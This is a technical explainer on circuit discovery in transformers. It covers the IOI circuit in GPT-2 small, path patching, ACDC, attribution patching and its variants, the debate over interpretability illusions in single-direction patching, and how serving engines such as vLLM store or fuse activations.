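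The difference arises because the stream is additive. An error in reconstructing an attention output affects one term, and the rest of the stream bypasses it. A poor reconstruction of a residual state can lose information from any earlier layer, and no path at that position bypasses it. A circuit with residual nodes is therefore affected by the autoencoder's errors at every layer. It may also include the same feature several times, because a feature that persists for five layers can appear as five nodes.

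Some uses of a circuit don't require knowing which head or MLP wrote a feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all professors were men and all nurses were women. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit and removed 55 that they judged irrelevant to the profession, many of which concerned gender. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. To do this, they needed to know only what each feature represented and that the classifier used it.

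### Patching a single direction

Instead of replacing a whole activation, one can replace only its component along one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $x$ and $x'$ are the activations for two inputs, the patched activation is

$$x + (v^\top x' - v^\top x)\, v$$

Patching a site along a single direction is a natural way to test whether the site encodes a particular variable. Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2023) finds such a direction by training it to change the model's output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that the resulting direction can be misleading because it may change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

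They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$ because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero. The patch therefore appears to have found where the network stores its input, even though it left the third unit unchanged.

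To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Wang and colleagues had found that a few heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last token that indicates which of the two names to avoid, mainly by whether it came first or second. Later heads, the name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "When Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary … John gave a drink to". The correct answer to both is "Mary", but patching in the position signal from the other prompt should make the name movers attend to "John" instead.

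They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which according to Wang and colleagues plays almost no part in the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. As a check, they removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so from the stream direction they removed the part that has no effect on the queries of the three main name movers.

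| Patched activation at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

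A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average scores the wrong name higher than the right one. At this depth, the stream at "to" must have encoded the position rather than the answer "Mary". The answer is the same in both prompts, so patching the whole stream would have changed nothing if the stream had already encoded it.

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect depended on dimensions that normally do nothing. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which seems to be the best evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They also suggest that this explains why Hase and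 colleagues could edit a fact by changing an MLP's weights whether or not the fact was stored there.

### The reply and the choice of site

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later weights ignore. They also argued that the test would reject even the third unit of the copying network. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and intervening with this vector yields an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

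This figure depends on how one scales the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the line spanned by the remaining part, which means rescaling that part to length 1. The output is then 5, but it is also 5 for the supposedly misleading direction, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in this example is artificial, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2 small, where the MLP has 768 outputs, the test did separate the two trained directions.

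Wu and colleagues also criticised the metric. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the other name, the logit difference falls by half but the model's answer stays the same. They prefer to count changed answers, and regard a rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their choice of metric by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

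Experiments by Wu and colleagues lend some support to that defence. They trained directions for the position of the names at several places in GPT-2 small and measured how often patching each one had the intended effect. At the last token, the success rate was about 11% for the stream entering layer 8, 48% for that layer's attention output and 69% for the stream leaving it. It was 0% for each of the layer's heads individually, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. Yet when Wu and colleagues trained a direction on all the heads but one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced the success rate most, so a rate near zero is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

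Both groups obtained their best results in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend it for this kind of search because every update at a position goes into the stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch. For the same reason, patching the stream reveals little about which components wrote the signal. The rise from 11% to 69% across layer 8 suggests that this layer writes most of it, and the attention output's score of 48% points to the layer's heads as the source. To identify the components involved, Makelov and colleagues measured what individual components write along their direction in the stream, and found the same heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had described.

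## Defining and finding a circuit over attention heads

One might claim that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small (layer then head, both counted from 0) signal which name to avoid. To be testable, the claim must also specify what happens to the other 140 heads during the test, at which tokens the four heads have this effect, and which later components may receive their outputs.

### What a list of heads leaves open

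*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes an ablation experiment by six choices: the granularity of the graph, the type of component to ablate, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way. The table below shows the choices behind the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and behind ACDC, the automated search method of Conmy and colleagues (2023). Its last two rows add two choices to the six: whether a head has one input or three, and what happens to components other than heads.

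| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Part to ablate | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Paths in the search, nodes in the test | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, value from another input | Another input in the search, mean in the test | Value from the corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified ones | All |
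| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it | Everything outside it |
| Head inputs | One, or separate query, key and value | Separate in the search only | Separate |
| MLPs, embeddings, normalisation | Always intact, or candidates for removal | Always intact | MLPs are candidates |

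Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, whereas ablating an edge changes it for only one of those components. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the logits. Paths allow the most specific claims, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer multiplies the number of paths at one token by 37, because a path can skip the layer or enter any of 12 heads through any of three inputs. Each MLP doubles the number. After 12 layers there are $74^{12}$ paths, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$.

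Experimenters should ablate the parts of the model that their claim is about, but they don't always. Wang and colleagues drew a circuit with arrows between attention heads, but tested it by keeping or removing whole nodes, as Miller and colleagues point out. In that test, a head inside the circuit could influence every later head, even without an arrow between them. The result is therefore evidence for the list of heads, but provides little evidence about the arrows.

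One can ablate or restore either the circuit or everything outside it, which gives four experiments. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should leave the model failing. Preserving the behaviour and bringing it back can both be taken as evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but preserving it is the stricter test. Miller and colleagues explain that clean activations restored in a corrupted run can reach the logits through edges outside the circuit. If one instead runs the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, the clean information can only travel inside it.

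The experimenter must also choose a measure of success. The IOI study used the logit difference between the two names. ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and so takes every token in the vocabulary into account. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score of the same circuit can change a great deal with these choices, so a score is hard to interpret unless they are reported.

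Tan and colleagues describe the connections from an earlier component to a later head's query, key and value inputs by three matrix products, $W_Q W_O$, $W_K W_O$ and $W_V W_O$. The earlier component writes its output through $W_O$, and the other matrices belong to the later head. A product near zero means the later head can hardly read the earlier component's output through that input. The products leave out normalisation, which Tan and colleagues say circuit methods usually count as part of the receiving component. Counting it there keeps the graph exact.

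### Counting the edges

Taking every head and every MLP as a node, and adding one node for the embeddings and one for the logits, gives 158 nodes for GPT-2 small. A head in layer $\ell$ (counted from 0) can read the embeddings, the $12\ell$ earlier heads and the $\ell$ earlier MLPs, so each of its three inputs has $1 + 13\ell$ incoming edges. The MLP in the same layer can also read that layer's 12 heads, which makes $13(\ell + 1)$ edges. The logits can read all 157 other nodes. The total is

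$$\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 12 \cdot 3\,(1 + 13\ell)}_{31{,}320 \text{ into heads}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 13(\ell + 1)}_{1{,}014 \text{ into MLPs}} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into logits}} = 32{,}491$$

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses this graph and reports that it has roughly 32,000 edges. About 96% of them end at a query, key or value input.

If each attention layer is one node, the same count gives 432 edges into attention layers, 156 into MLPs and 25 into the logits, or 613 in all. That is few enough to patch every edge separately, and the graph can still show that layer 8 affects the queries of layer 9. But a circuit over whole layers has to keep or drop all the heads in a layer together, even when they have opposite effects. On IOI prompts, for example, head 10.0 raises the logit of the correct name relative to the wrong one, while head 10.7 lowers it.

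A list of heads without edges can distinguish head 10.0 from head 10.7, but it can't specify the route through which a head acts. Wang and colleagues report that heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the correct answer through the values of certain later heads, and seem to work against it through the keys of the same heads. A list has to include or exclude each head as a whole, but a graph that separates each head's key and value inputs can keep the value edges and drop the key edges.

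A circuit defined by edges can still include chains that the model doesn't need. If it contains the edges from A to B, from D to B, from B to C and from B to E, then it contains all four chains through B, even if the model only needs A–B–C and D–B–E. The graph of 32,491 edges also uses the same node for a head at every token. Separate copies for the 14 tokens of the running example raise the number of edges to about 450,000, not counting the edges through which attention connects different tokens.

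### The IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads in seven classes. They assign each head to the token where it does its work and put the total at 1.1% of all combinations of head and token. In the running example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
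| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
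| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Various names | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, "John". Together the heads carry out something close to the short rule for the task.

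### Path patching back from the logits

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the output and asking, step by step, which heads directly affect the part they had just identified. Patching a whole head can't answer this, because its effect may pass through other heads on the way. They therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the effect of a sender head $h$ on a receiver $R$. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of some later heads or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four runs:

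1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Do the same for a prompt with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its stored output, except for $h$, which gets its output from the prompt with unrelated names. Let the MLPs and the normalisation respond to the change, and record what arrives at $R$.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded value at $R$, let everything after $R$ respond, and measure the logit difference.

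Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route from $h$ to $R$ that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so what Wang and colleagues call a direct effect includes any effect of $h$ on $R$ through MLPs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a narrower operation that replaces only the sender's term in the receiver's input. This patches a single edge in the 32,491-edge graph, whereas one arrow in the IOI diagram can stand for many edges that run through MLPs.

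Path patching from each head to the logits had a large effect for only a few heads in the last layers. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The first three heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction that raises its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ and by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five resulting logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pass the same test at 98% if the sign of $W_{OV}$ is reversed.

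The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching to their queries picked out the four S-inhibition heads. Corrupting this path for all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". To separate what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from prompts that reversed either the order of the names, or which name was repeated, or both. With $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{tok}}$ equal to 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one (and $s_{\text{tok}} = 0$ for unrelated names), the results fit

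$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. Reversing only the position signal took the difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, so the model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position in question seems to be relative. When the patched outputs came from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two Johns, the logit difference hardly changed.

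The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but transmit the position of the first, so some earlier head must have brought that position to the second "John". Path patching to the values of the S-inhibition heads identified heads 0.1 and 3.0, which attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to the token after it. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which generally attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They can do this only if an earlier head has marked "went" as the token after "John", and path patching to their keys identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. Patching to the keys of the S-inhibition heads identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less distinct.

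This part of the account is less well supported than the part near the output. Wang and colleagues did not check the duplicate token heads' weights to see whether these heads copy positions. They also did not investigate how induction heads, which are known for predicting repeated text, pass on a position instead. But they showed that reversing the position signal in the outputs of these two classes of head has at least 88% of the effect of reversing it in the S-inhibition heads.

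Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads by checking whether the circuit was missing any. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit, choosing the cut-off arbitrarily. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and one of the others, 11.2, mostly attends to "John" and copies it. Almost a third of the circuit's heads are therefore included because of what they do when the name movers are ablated.

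### The MLPs that stayed in place

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs, embeddings or normalisation when they tested the circuit. In separate experiments, removing any one MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing only the first reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing every MLP except the first lowered the difference to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

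The model can therefore do the task without any single later MLP, but it needs them as a group, and the circuit doesn't specify what they contribute. Saying that these 26 heads perform the task means that they perform it together with 12 intact MLPs. Leaving the MLPs out of the circuit is easier to defend for IOI than for many other tasks, since only heads can move the names between tokens. But if an MLP turned the output of an induction head into a form that the S-inhibition heads could use, path patching would still show this as a direct connection between heads.

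### Pruning one edge at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work and judgement. ACDC automates the selection of edges, though not their interpretation. It starts with the full graph and moves backwards from the logits. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the contribution along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the current graph and $e$ the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

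$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{H \setminus e}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_H) < \tau$$

where each $p$ is a distribution over the next token. Otherwise the edge stays. A node that has lost all its outgoing edges drops out, and so do the edges that lead into it. A larger threshold $\tau$ yields a smaller circuit, and nothing in the method determines the right value. Each removal can add up to $\tau$ to the divergence, so thousands of harmless-looking cuts can add up to a considerable error.

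Because ACDC never restores an edge after removing it, the order of the tests matters. Suppose that two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough. Cutting the first one tested changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The second is now necessary, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first edge instead. The resulting circuit can reproduce the behaviour while leaving out half of a redundant mechanism.

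The method is also slow because every test requires a run of the model. Finding the circuit for one task can take tens of thousands of runs, even in GPT-2 small.

### Scoring all edges at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Nanda treats the model as a linear function of each activation in the neighbourhood of one run, so that the effect of a patch is the change in the activation times the slope of the metric. For an activation $a$ patched from the clean run into the corrupted one, the estimated effect on the metric $M$ is

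$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^\top \, \nabla_a M \big|_{\text{corr}}$$

Two forward passes provide the activations and one backward pass provides all the gradients, however many activations there are. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than separately patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues developed into a method for finding circuits, applies the same idea to edges. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

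$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $x$, $z_u^*$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. This version patches corrupted values into the clean run, so it takes the gradient on the clean run. Nanda suggests imagining that each component reads its own copy of the residual stream. The gradient with respect to that copy includes the effects that pass through $v$ and excludes those that bypass it. An attention head has three such gradients, one each for its query, key and value inputs. The experimenter ranks the edges by score and keeps the highest, up to a set limit.

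The score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores. If one holds the normalisation scale fixed, the scores of all edges into an input also add up to that input's score. Head scores from different layers don't add up in this way, because a later head's change may already include the effect of an earlier one.

Nanda tried the method on IOI and recovered some of the connections that path patching had found. The two main induction heads and head 3.0 strongly affect S-inhibition head 8.6 through its values, and 8.6 affects the name movers through their queries. Nanda recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses and confirming the top candidates by actual patching.

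### Why the estimate suits head outputs

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with real patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but badly for residual-stream states and the output of the first MLP. A linear estimate is most accurate when the change is small relative to the rest of the residual stream. One head's output is usually a small part of that sum, whereas patching a residual-stream site can change nearly everything at that position.

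Normalisation makes this worse. Take a stream with only two coordinates, ignore the subtraction of the mean, and let the metric be the second coordinate after division by the length:

$$M(x, y) = \frac{y}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}, \qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial y} = \frac{x^2}{(x^2 + y^2)^{3/2}}$$

At a corrupted state of $(4, -3)$, the metric is −0.6 and its slope in the second coordinate is 0.128. If a head changes that coordinate by 0.5, the linear estimate is 0.064 and the true change is 0.070, an error of about 9%. Replacing the whole state with a clean state of $(4, 3)$ gives an estimate of 0.77 and a true change of 1.2, an error of 36%. In the extreme case, a change along the direction of the stream itself, the slope is exactly zero because scaling a vector up or down leaves its normalised version the same. The linear estimate would therefore be zero even for a patch that reverses the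 vector.

Nanda expected patches near the last layer to be almost exact, because little computation remains after them, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate. One possible remedy is to hold the normalisation scale constant while taking the gradient, provided the model doesn't use normalisation for any real computation.

The estimate can be poor even for a head output. If a patch moves an attention weight from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the slope at the starting point is close to zero, so the estimate misses most of the effect. Like a single real patch, the method also fails when an effect depends on two changes at once, because it varies one activation while holding the others fixed.

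### Averaging the gradient along the way

A gradient from only one run can overestimate or underestimate an edge's effect. Suppose an edge's contribution $u$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is $\max(0, u - 1)$. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 2 to 0. The slope at the clean value is 1, so EAP predicts a fall of 3. The slope at the corrupted value is 0, which would predict no fall. Averaging the slopes at 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 gives 0.75, so the predicted fall is 2.25. With more points, the prediction approaches the true fall of 2.

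EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), due to Hanna and colleagues, does this for a whole model. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt, the method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two and averages the gradients:

$$g_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

This takes $m$ backward passes instead of one, which is still negligible compared with tens of thousands of runs. The average is only approximate for a single edge, even with many steps, because blending the embeddings changes every activation in the model, not just the one on that edge. The blends, such as a vector halfway between "Mary" and "Alice", are also inputs that never occur in real text.

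Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this method to look for edges that make a model predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and an inanimate cause after "The victim was blinded by the". Their metric was the mean logit of several hundred nouns for persons minus that of several hundred inanimate nouns. They ranked the edges of four models with EAP-IG, patched the top edges from the clean run into the corrupted run, and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the difference. This set contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The most important components were mostly MLPs, and attention heads contributed much less. A search that kept all MLPs intact, like the one for IOI, could not have shown this.

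### Circuits that depend on position

ACDC and EAP usually assign each edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this. An edge with a positive effect at one token and a negative effect at another can look unimportant because the effects cancel out. An edge with a large effect at one token can also rank below edges with small effects at many tokens. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, allowing scores to cancel across tokens replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different samples of prompts. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

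Scoring each token separately requires a new kind of edge, because EAP's formula only connects components at the same token. Attention connects a head's key and value at one token to its output at another. To score such an edge, Haklay and colleagues recompute the head's output with a single corrupted query, key or value and multiply the change by the gradient at the head's output. For a value the calculation is simple. If the head at position $i$ attends to position $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$, and $\nabla_i M$ is the gradient with respect to its output there, the score is

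$$A_{ij} \left( W_O (v_j^* - v_j) \right)^\top \nabla_i M$$

A corrupted query or key also changes the attention weights, so the softmax has to be part of the calculation.

Prompts of different lengths are another difficulty, since the seventh token of one may have a different role from the seventh token of another. Wang and colleagues avoided this by identifying five tokens that each have the same role in all their templates, such as the second mention of the subject. Haklay and colleagues generalised the idea with a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the subject span, although they differ in length. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the schemas and applied them to the prompts.

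These schemas worked better when the language model also received a list of the tokens that most affected the model under study. One task used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 41. With the list, the language model split the starting year into two spans, the century and the last two digits, as human annotators had done. Without the list, it treated the year as one span. On this task, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small were as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also needed fewer edges on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

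### Learning to select edges

The methods described so far run a new search for each task. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train one policy on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it removes a batch of up to 30 edges, removes all edges out of one component, or stops. It is rewarded for leaving fewer edges and penalized heavily if the circuit's output drifts too far from the full model's. On seven new tasks, the policy kept 480 to 1,175 edges without further training and 290 to 700 after brief additional training. Khadka concedes that a separate search for each task still finds smaller circuits with less computation. The policy also can't recover an edge that EAP-IG ranked below the top 3,000.

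Tan and colleagues observe that scoring edges separately ignores how they interact. If two edges change the same input of a component by small amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately $\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2$, where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. They trained a graph neural network on models whose circuits they already knew. The network can exchange information between neighbouring edges before scoring them. On 16 unseen cases, the median probability that a true circuit edge scored higher than an edge outside the circuit was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without the exchange of information.

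Tan and colleagues needed to know the correct circuits, so they had to use small transformers trained to follow hand-written programs. These models have no normalisation layers, so they lack one of the main sources of error that Nanda found in GPT-2 small.

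## Which activations a running model stores

To patch a head, a researcher must be able to read or change its contribution while the program runs. The model's equations define many more quantities than the program keeps. A program materialises a quantity if it computes the quantity and holds it in memory as a separate tensor, an array of numbers that other code can access. Interpretability tools mainly use hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen module (a named part of the model's code) runs. A hook can reach only the tensors that enter or leave the module.

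In the earlier example with two heads, a program that multiplies the stacked vector by the whole output matrix stores only the total, $(4, 4, 0, 3)$. The first head's contribution of 3 to the third coordinate may exist briefly inside the processor, where no hook can read it.

On graphics processors (GPUs), moving data to and from memory often takes longer than computing with it. Engineers therefore fuse several operations into one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU), which keeps intermediate results on the chip and writes only the final ones to memory. Serving engines, which run models for many users at once, fuse operations wherever they can. The fused kernel gives the same answer up to rounding, but the intermediate tensors are not available afterwards.

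### The residual stream

In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, each layer of a Llama model receives two tensors and returns two. In the notation used earlier for one layer:

1. The first normalisation adds the two incoming tensors. It keeps the sum $x$ and passes on a normalised copy.
2. Attention computes its output from the normalised copy.
3. The second normalisation adds that output to $x$. It keeps the sum $x^{\text{mid}}$ and again passes on a normalised copy.
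4. The MLP computes its output, and the layer returns this output and $x^{\text{mid}}$ without adding them.

The state after the layer, $x^{\text{out}}$, therefore isn't computed until the next layer's first normalisation. A hook that reads only the first returned tensor gets the MLP's output, even though the code names it `hidden_states`. One has to add the two tensors to read the residual-stream site, and can patch in a stored value by putting it in the second tensor and zeros in the first.

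The reference code for the fused step in vLLM adds the tensors in 32-bit precision, stores a copy rounded to the model's number format, and normalises the unrounded sum. The stored stream can therefore differ slightly from the vector that the next component reads. Modular's *RMSNormResidualAdd* kernel also combines addition and normalisation and returns both results. Both kernels keep the running sum because a later layer needs it.

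### Models with parallel blocks

Some models have no state between attention and the MLP, because both read the same input. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the update for its 20-billion-parameter model as

$$x^{\text{out}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

The developers meant to use a single normalisation, but an oversight in the code left two with separate learned parameters. They noticed too late to restart training.

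Such a model never computes $x^{\text{mid}}$, because its equations don't contain it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 states of the stream in GPT-J, another parallel model. These are the embedding and the state after each of the 28 layers. A sequential model of the same depth would have 57. Parallel blocks also remove edges from the graph, because the MLP doesn't receive the outputs of the heads in its own layer. If GPT-2 small had this design, its graph would lose 144 of its 32,491 edges.

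The code for Cohere's parallel models in vLLM adds the old state, the attention output and the MLP output in one line. Its layers also return two tensors, but the first is the complete new state and the second is the old one. Adding them, which is necessary for Llama, would count the old state twice. Anyone writing a tool for several models therefore has to check what each tensor contains, and can't rely on its name or position.

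### The attention output of a whole layer

On a single GPU, the per-layer attention output is usually easy to get. In vLLM's Llama code, the attention module multiplies the head vectors from the attention kernel by the output matrix and returns the product. A hook on the module's output therefore reads the sum of all head outputs plus any output bias. Despite its name, the variable `attn_output` holds the stacked head vectors before this multiplication.

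Large models often need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of every layer's weights. The usual scheme, as *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) describes it, divides the attention heads evenly among the GPUs. With 32 heads on four GPUs, each GPU runs eight heads and multiplies their vectors by the matching slices of the output matrix. It then holds a partial sum of eight head outputs. An all-reduce adds the partial sums and gives every GPU the total.

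If the two heads in the small example ran on separate GPUs, the first GPU would hold $(2, 1, 3, -1)$ and the second $(2, 3, -3, 4)$. The all-reduce would add these vectors and give both GPUs $(4, 4, 0, 3)$. In this unusual case, the program does store the head outputs, because each partial sum has only one term. If the layer has an output bias, vLLM adds it only on the first GPU so that the total includes it once.

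The module that multiplies by the output matrix normally performs the all-reduce and returns the complete attention output. A setting makes it skip the all-reduce and return the partial sum instead. A fused kernel can then take the partial sums and do the all-reduce, the addition to the residual stream and the next normalisation together. vLLM's version of this kernel returns the normalised result and the new residual stream, and it writes the new stream over the partial sum, so no tensor in memory then holds the attention output.

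This fusion is used for speed, and vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* gives an indicative gain of 5–20%. It lists the fusion as on by default for models split across Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. The fusion applies only when the engine processes relatively few tokens at once. For two GPUs the limit is a tensor of 64 MB, or 8,192 tokens if the stream has width 4,096 and each number takes two bytes. The same server may therefore form the attention output for one batch and not for the next, though users can turn the fusion off.

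A tool could instead subtract the old stream from the new one, since the kernel leaves the old stream in place, but rounding can erase small contributions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 100 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate of the stream is 100 and attention adds 0.2, the stored sum is still 100 and the subtraction gives 0. Multiplying the head vectors by the output matrix again avoids this problem.

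In GPT-NeoX-20B, which uses parallel blocks, each GPU adds its partial attention and MLP results before a single all-reduce, so no GPU holds the complete attention output. *GPT-NeoX-20B* cites a 15% gain in throughput from this arrangement in an earlier code base. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) describes applying the output matrices of attention and the MLP together in one multiplication, so that even the partial attention sum on each GPU has no separate tensor.

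### Head vectors and head outputs

The head vectors are still available under these optimisations because the output matrix takes them as its input. Each GPU holds the complete vectors for its own heads, so a tool can read them without an all-reduce, but a tool that reads every head must collect vectors from every GPU. The full-width head outputs are normally not stored, because multiplying the stacked head vectors by the output matrix also sums over the heads.

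A head-level experiment rarely needs them. If a researcher replaces $z^h$ with $z'^h$, the layer's output changes by $W_O^h(z'^h - z^h)$, which is exactly the change that replacing the head output would cause. Every later component receives the same input either way. Measuring a head's direct effect on the logits doesn't require the head output either. For a direction $u$ in the stream, such as the one that separates "Mary" from "John",

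$$u^\top (W_O^h z^h) = (W_O^{h\top} u)^\top z^h$$

One can therefore convert $u$ once for each head and compare it with the short head vector, after allowing for the normalisation scale.

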